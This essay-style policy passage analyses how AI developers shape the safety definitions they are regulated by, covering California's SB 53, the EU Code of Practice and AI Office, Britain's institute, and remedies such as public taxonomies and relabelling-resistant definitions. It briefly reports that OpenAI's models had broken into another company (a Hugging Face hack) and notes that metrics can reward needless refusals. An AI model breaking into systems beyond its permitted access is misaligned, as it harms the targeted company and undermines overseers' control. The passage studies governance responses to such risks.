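In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, explains that this happens because a company has a lot to gain or lose from a rule, while each member of the public has very little at stake. Suppose a narrow definition saves one company $50 million a year and costs each of 40 million Californians $2. The public loses $80 million, more than the company gains, but each person loses too little to justify hiring a lobbyist.

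Regulators also depend on companies to explain how the technology works. Dickinson argues that large companies use this dependence to present their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that rivals with different technology or less money will struggle to follow them.

Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators hurried to pass it because they feared voters would approve a privacy ballot measure funded by a real-estate magnate. Dickinson writes that industry groups tried to shape the bill instead of killing it, partly by "embedding favorable definitions". The law still gave people new rights over their data, and Dickinson doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. Companies were protecting their businesses, and legislators took their advice because they wanted a workable law.

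This theory doesn't imply that companies always want narrow definitions, since a broad one can help a company if it costs rivals more. That complicates the most obvious evidence against the critics' argument, which is that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 a year after lobbying against it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes further, calling on governments to require developers, companies that host models, and even users to secure the systems they control.

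Before making the request in California, OpenAI had spent heavily on new safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A law requiring similar work from everyone would impose that cost on its competitors too. If the monitoring cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, but 10% at one earning $500 million. None of this shows that OpenAI's proposal is bad or insincere, since its models had just broken into another company.

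The business groups that wanted further amendments to SB 53 also asked for it to cover smaller companies. They objected that the law focused on companies with large revenues, when a smaller one such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek could build an equally risky model. Their members might have benefited from duties on smaller rivals, but the governor's working group had given the same warning.

Anthropic's support for the bill can also be interpreted in two ways. A law based largely on Anthropic's existing practices would require it to change little. But Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and a legal duty would make it harder for Anthropic to cut back its own.

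The European Code provides some evidence that companies don't simply write themselves easy rules. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 developers that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign and still opposes it publicly. Meta presumably expects the Code to be a burden, even though developers had the leading role in writing it.

A company benefits most clearly from a narrow definition when a broad one would expose it alone to penalties or embarrassment, as with incident reports and broken promises. Even then, a company sometimes chooses the broader meaning. OpenAI called Astra Critical, although the vague wording of its threshold would have allowed it not to. It would be more accurate for critics to say that developers benefit from definitions that fit their own position, which are often but not always narrow.

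### Who can correct a definition

Once a company publishes its terms, outsiders can hold it to them. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, which it could do only because OpenAI had published that framework. California's SB 53, which the state's Attorney General enforces, had taken effect the month before, so the group could also accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

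Developer-written definitions can also be quicker to put into practice. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends the idea of one company stopping its research on more capable models without waiting for the others. The company could define the pause around its existing teams, which would cause less disruption than a common definition, and then work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition. This is a good argument for letting companies write the first version, but a much weaker one for letting them keep control of later versions, which in several places nobody else has full power to change.

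California's July bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer. The September amendments instead have the Department of Technology make recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. Neither version gave an official the power to rewrite a company's capability thresholds.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena objects that it is enforcing "against definitions it has little power over". If a developer has chosen a weak threshold and met it, the Office has to argue that the threshold was inappropriate, which is harder than showing that a developer missed its threshold. For high-risk systems, the European Commission can write its own technical specifications only if the standards committees fail to produce adequate ones.

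Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit Britain's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds, listed ahead of the lack of powers to see models or stop their release. The committee also warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

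Regulators and developers also recruit from the same small group of experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group behind SB 53 and helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on how to implement the law. He now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI, and one of Cuéllar's co-authors has joined the California office that receives incident reports. The people best able to challenge a developer's definition may therefore have worked for a developer or hope to. Such moves are common in technical fields and don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

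Some correction happens, and much faster than the 42 years the FTC took to withdraw its guidance on the cigarette test. But it has often followed a public embarrassment, so the critics are right that it is unreliable. OpenAI proposed its amendment to SB 53 a month after disclosing the Hugging Face hack, and nobody had used the law's wording to prevent the hack or to require a report of it.

### What each remedy would change

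Martino Lena proposes a public list, or taxonomy, of the judgement calls developers make. Companies would still control their own definitions, but their choices would be easier to see. The list could cover steps from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release, and the next revision of the Code of Practice would require developers to record their decisions under its headings. The Office could then compare companies. If nine developers counted dangerous medical advice as unsafe and a tenth didn't, the tenth would have to explain why.

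Martino Lena thinks asking regulators for fixed safety standards is too optimistic while the technology is changing so fast, and a taxonomy avoids that problem. She also thinks the Office could start from documents companies have already published. The main weakness is that a developer could record a poor choice, justify it in two bland sentences and proceed with it.

Ziosi and colleagues explain in a Carnegie report that under California's "trust but verify" approach, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The evidence should also help legislators write better rules later. Verification would catch a company that lied or miscounted, but not one that counted correctly under a narrow definition, unless the verifiers could also question the definition.

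SB 53 also relies more on trust than on verification. The July proposal would have required independent audits starting in 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow, but the September amendments removed that requirement. The Carnegie report calls the law a first step and says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

A third approach would make the definition harder to evade. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They expect companies to relabel their work to get around such a limit. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as work on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield instead propose exempting activities such as narrowly defined safety work and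 product development, and would drop some of these exemptions if they proved too hard to judge.

Suppose the limit is 50 units of computing power and a company uses 70 to train a new model. Under a loose definition, it could meet the limit by adding some safety experiments to the training run and calling 20 of the units "safety research". If doubtful work counted towards the limit, the company would have to cut 20 units. Westover and Sheffield accept that this would count some work that doesn't speed up AI progress, because they consider it worse to leave out work that does.

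In a test of chatbot answers, the same preference would reward a model for refusing ordinary medical questions, so the definition would also need a penalty for needless refusals.

The Commons committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, and it wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. Dickinson would probably expect companies to capture that process too. He prefers general law, such as negligence, which judges can apply to new technology without a special definition of AI safety.

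The remedies would have quite different effects on the invented company, which reported that 1.2% of its chatbot's answers were unsafe when 5.0% were either against its policy or likely to cause harm:

| Remedy | Who would decide what "unsafe" means | What would happen to the 1.2% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Public taxonomy | The company | It would stay, with a published explanation of why harmful advice outside the policy didn't count |
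| Trust but verify | The company | An outside checker would confirm that 12 answers in 1,000 broke the policy |
| Definition that resists relabelling | Whoever wrote the law or agreement, with doubtful cases counting as unsafe | It would rise to at least 5.0% |
| Government threshold | Ministers, answerable to Parliament | The company would have to recalculate it under the public definition and meet a public limit |
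| General law | A court, after someone was hurt | It might serve as evidence, but the court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care |

For bad advice about painkillers, a public taxonomy and the courts might be enough, because injured customers can show what the company's definition missed. In an engineered epidemic, that evidence would come far too late, so it makes more sense to count doubtful cases as dangerous, even if developers then hold back some models that would have done no harm. Someone would need the authority to impose such a definition on companies that disagreed. Britain's institute has no such authority, and the EU's AI Office still works largely with definitions that the companies chose.
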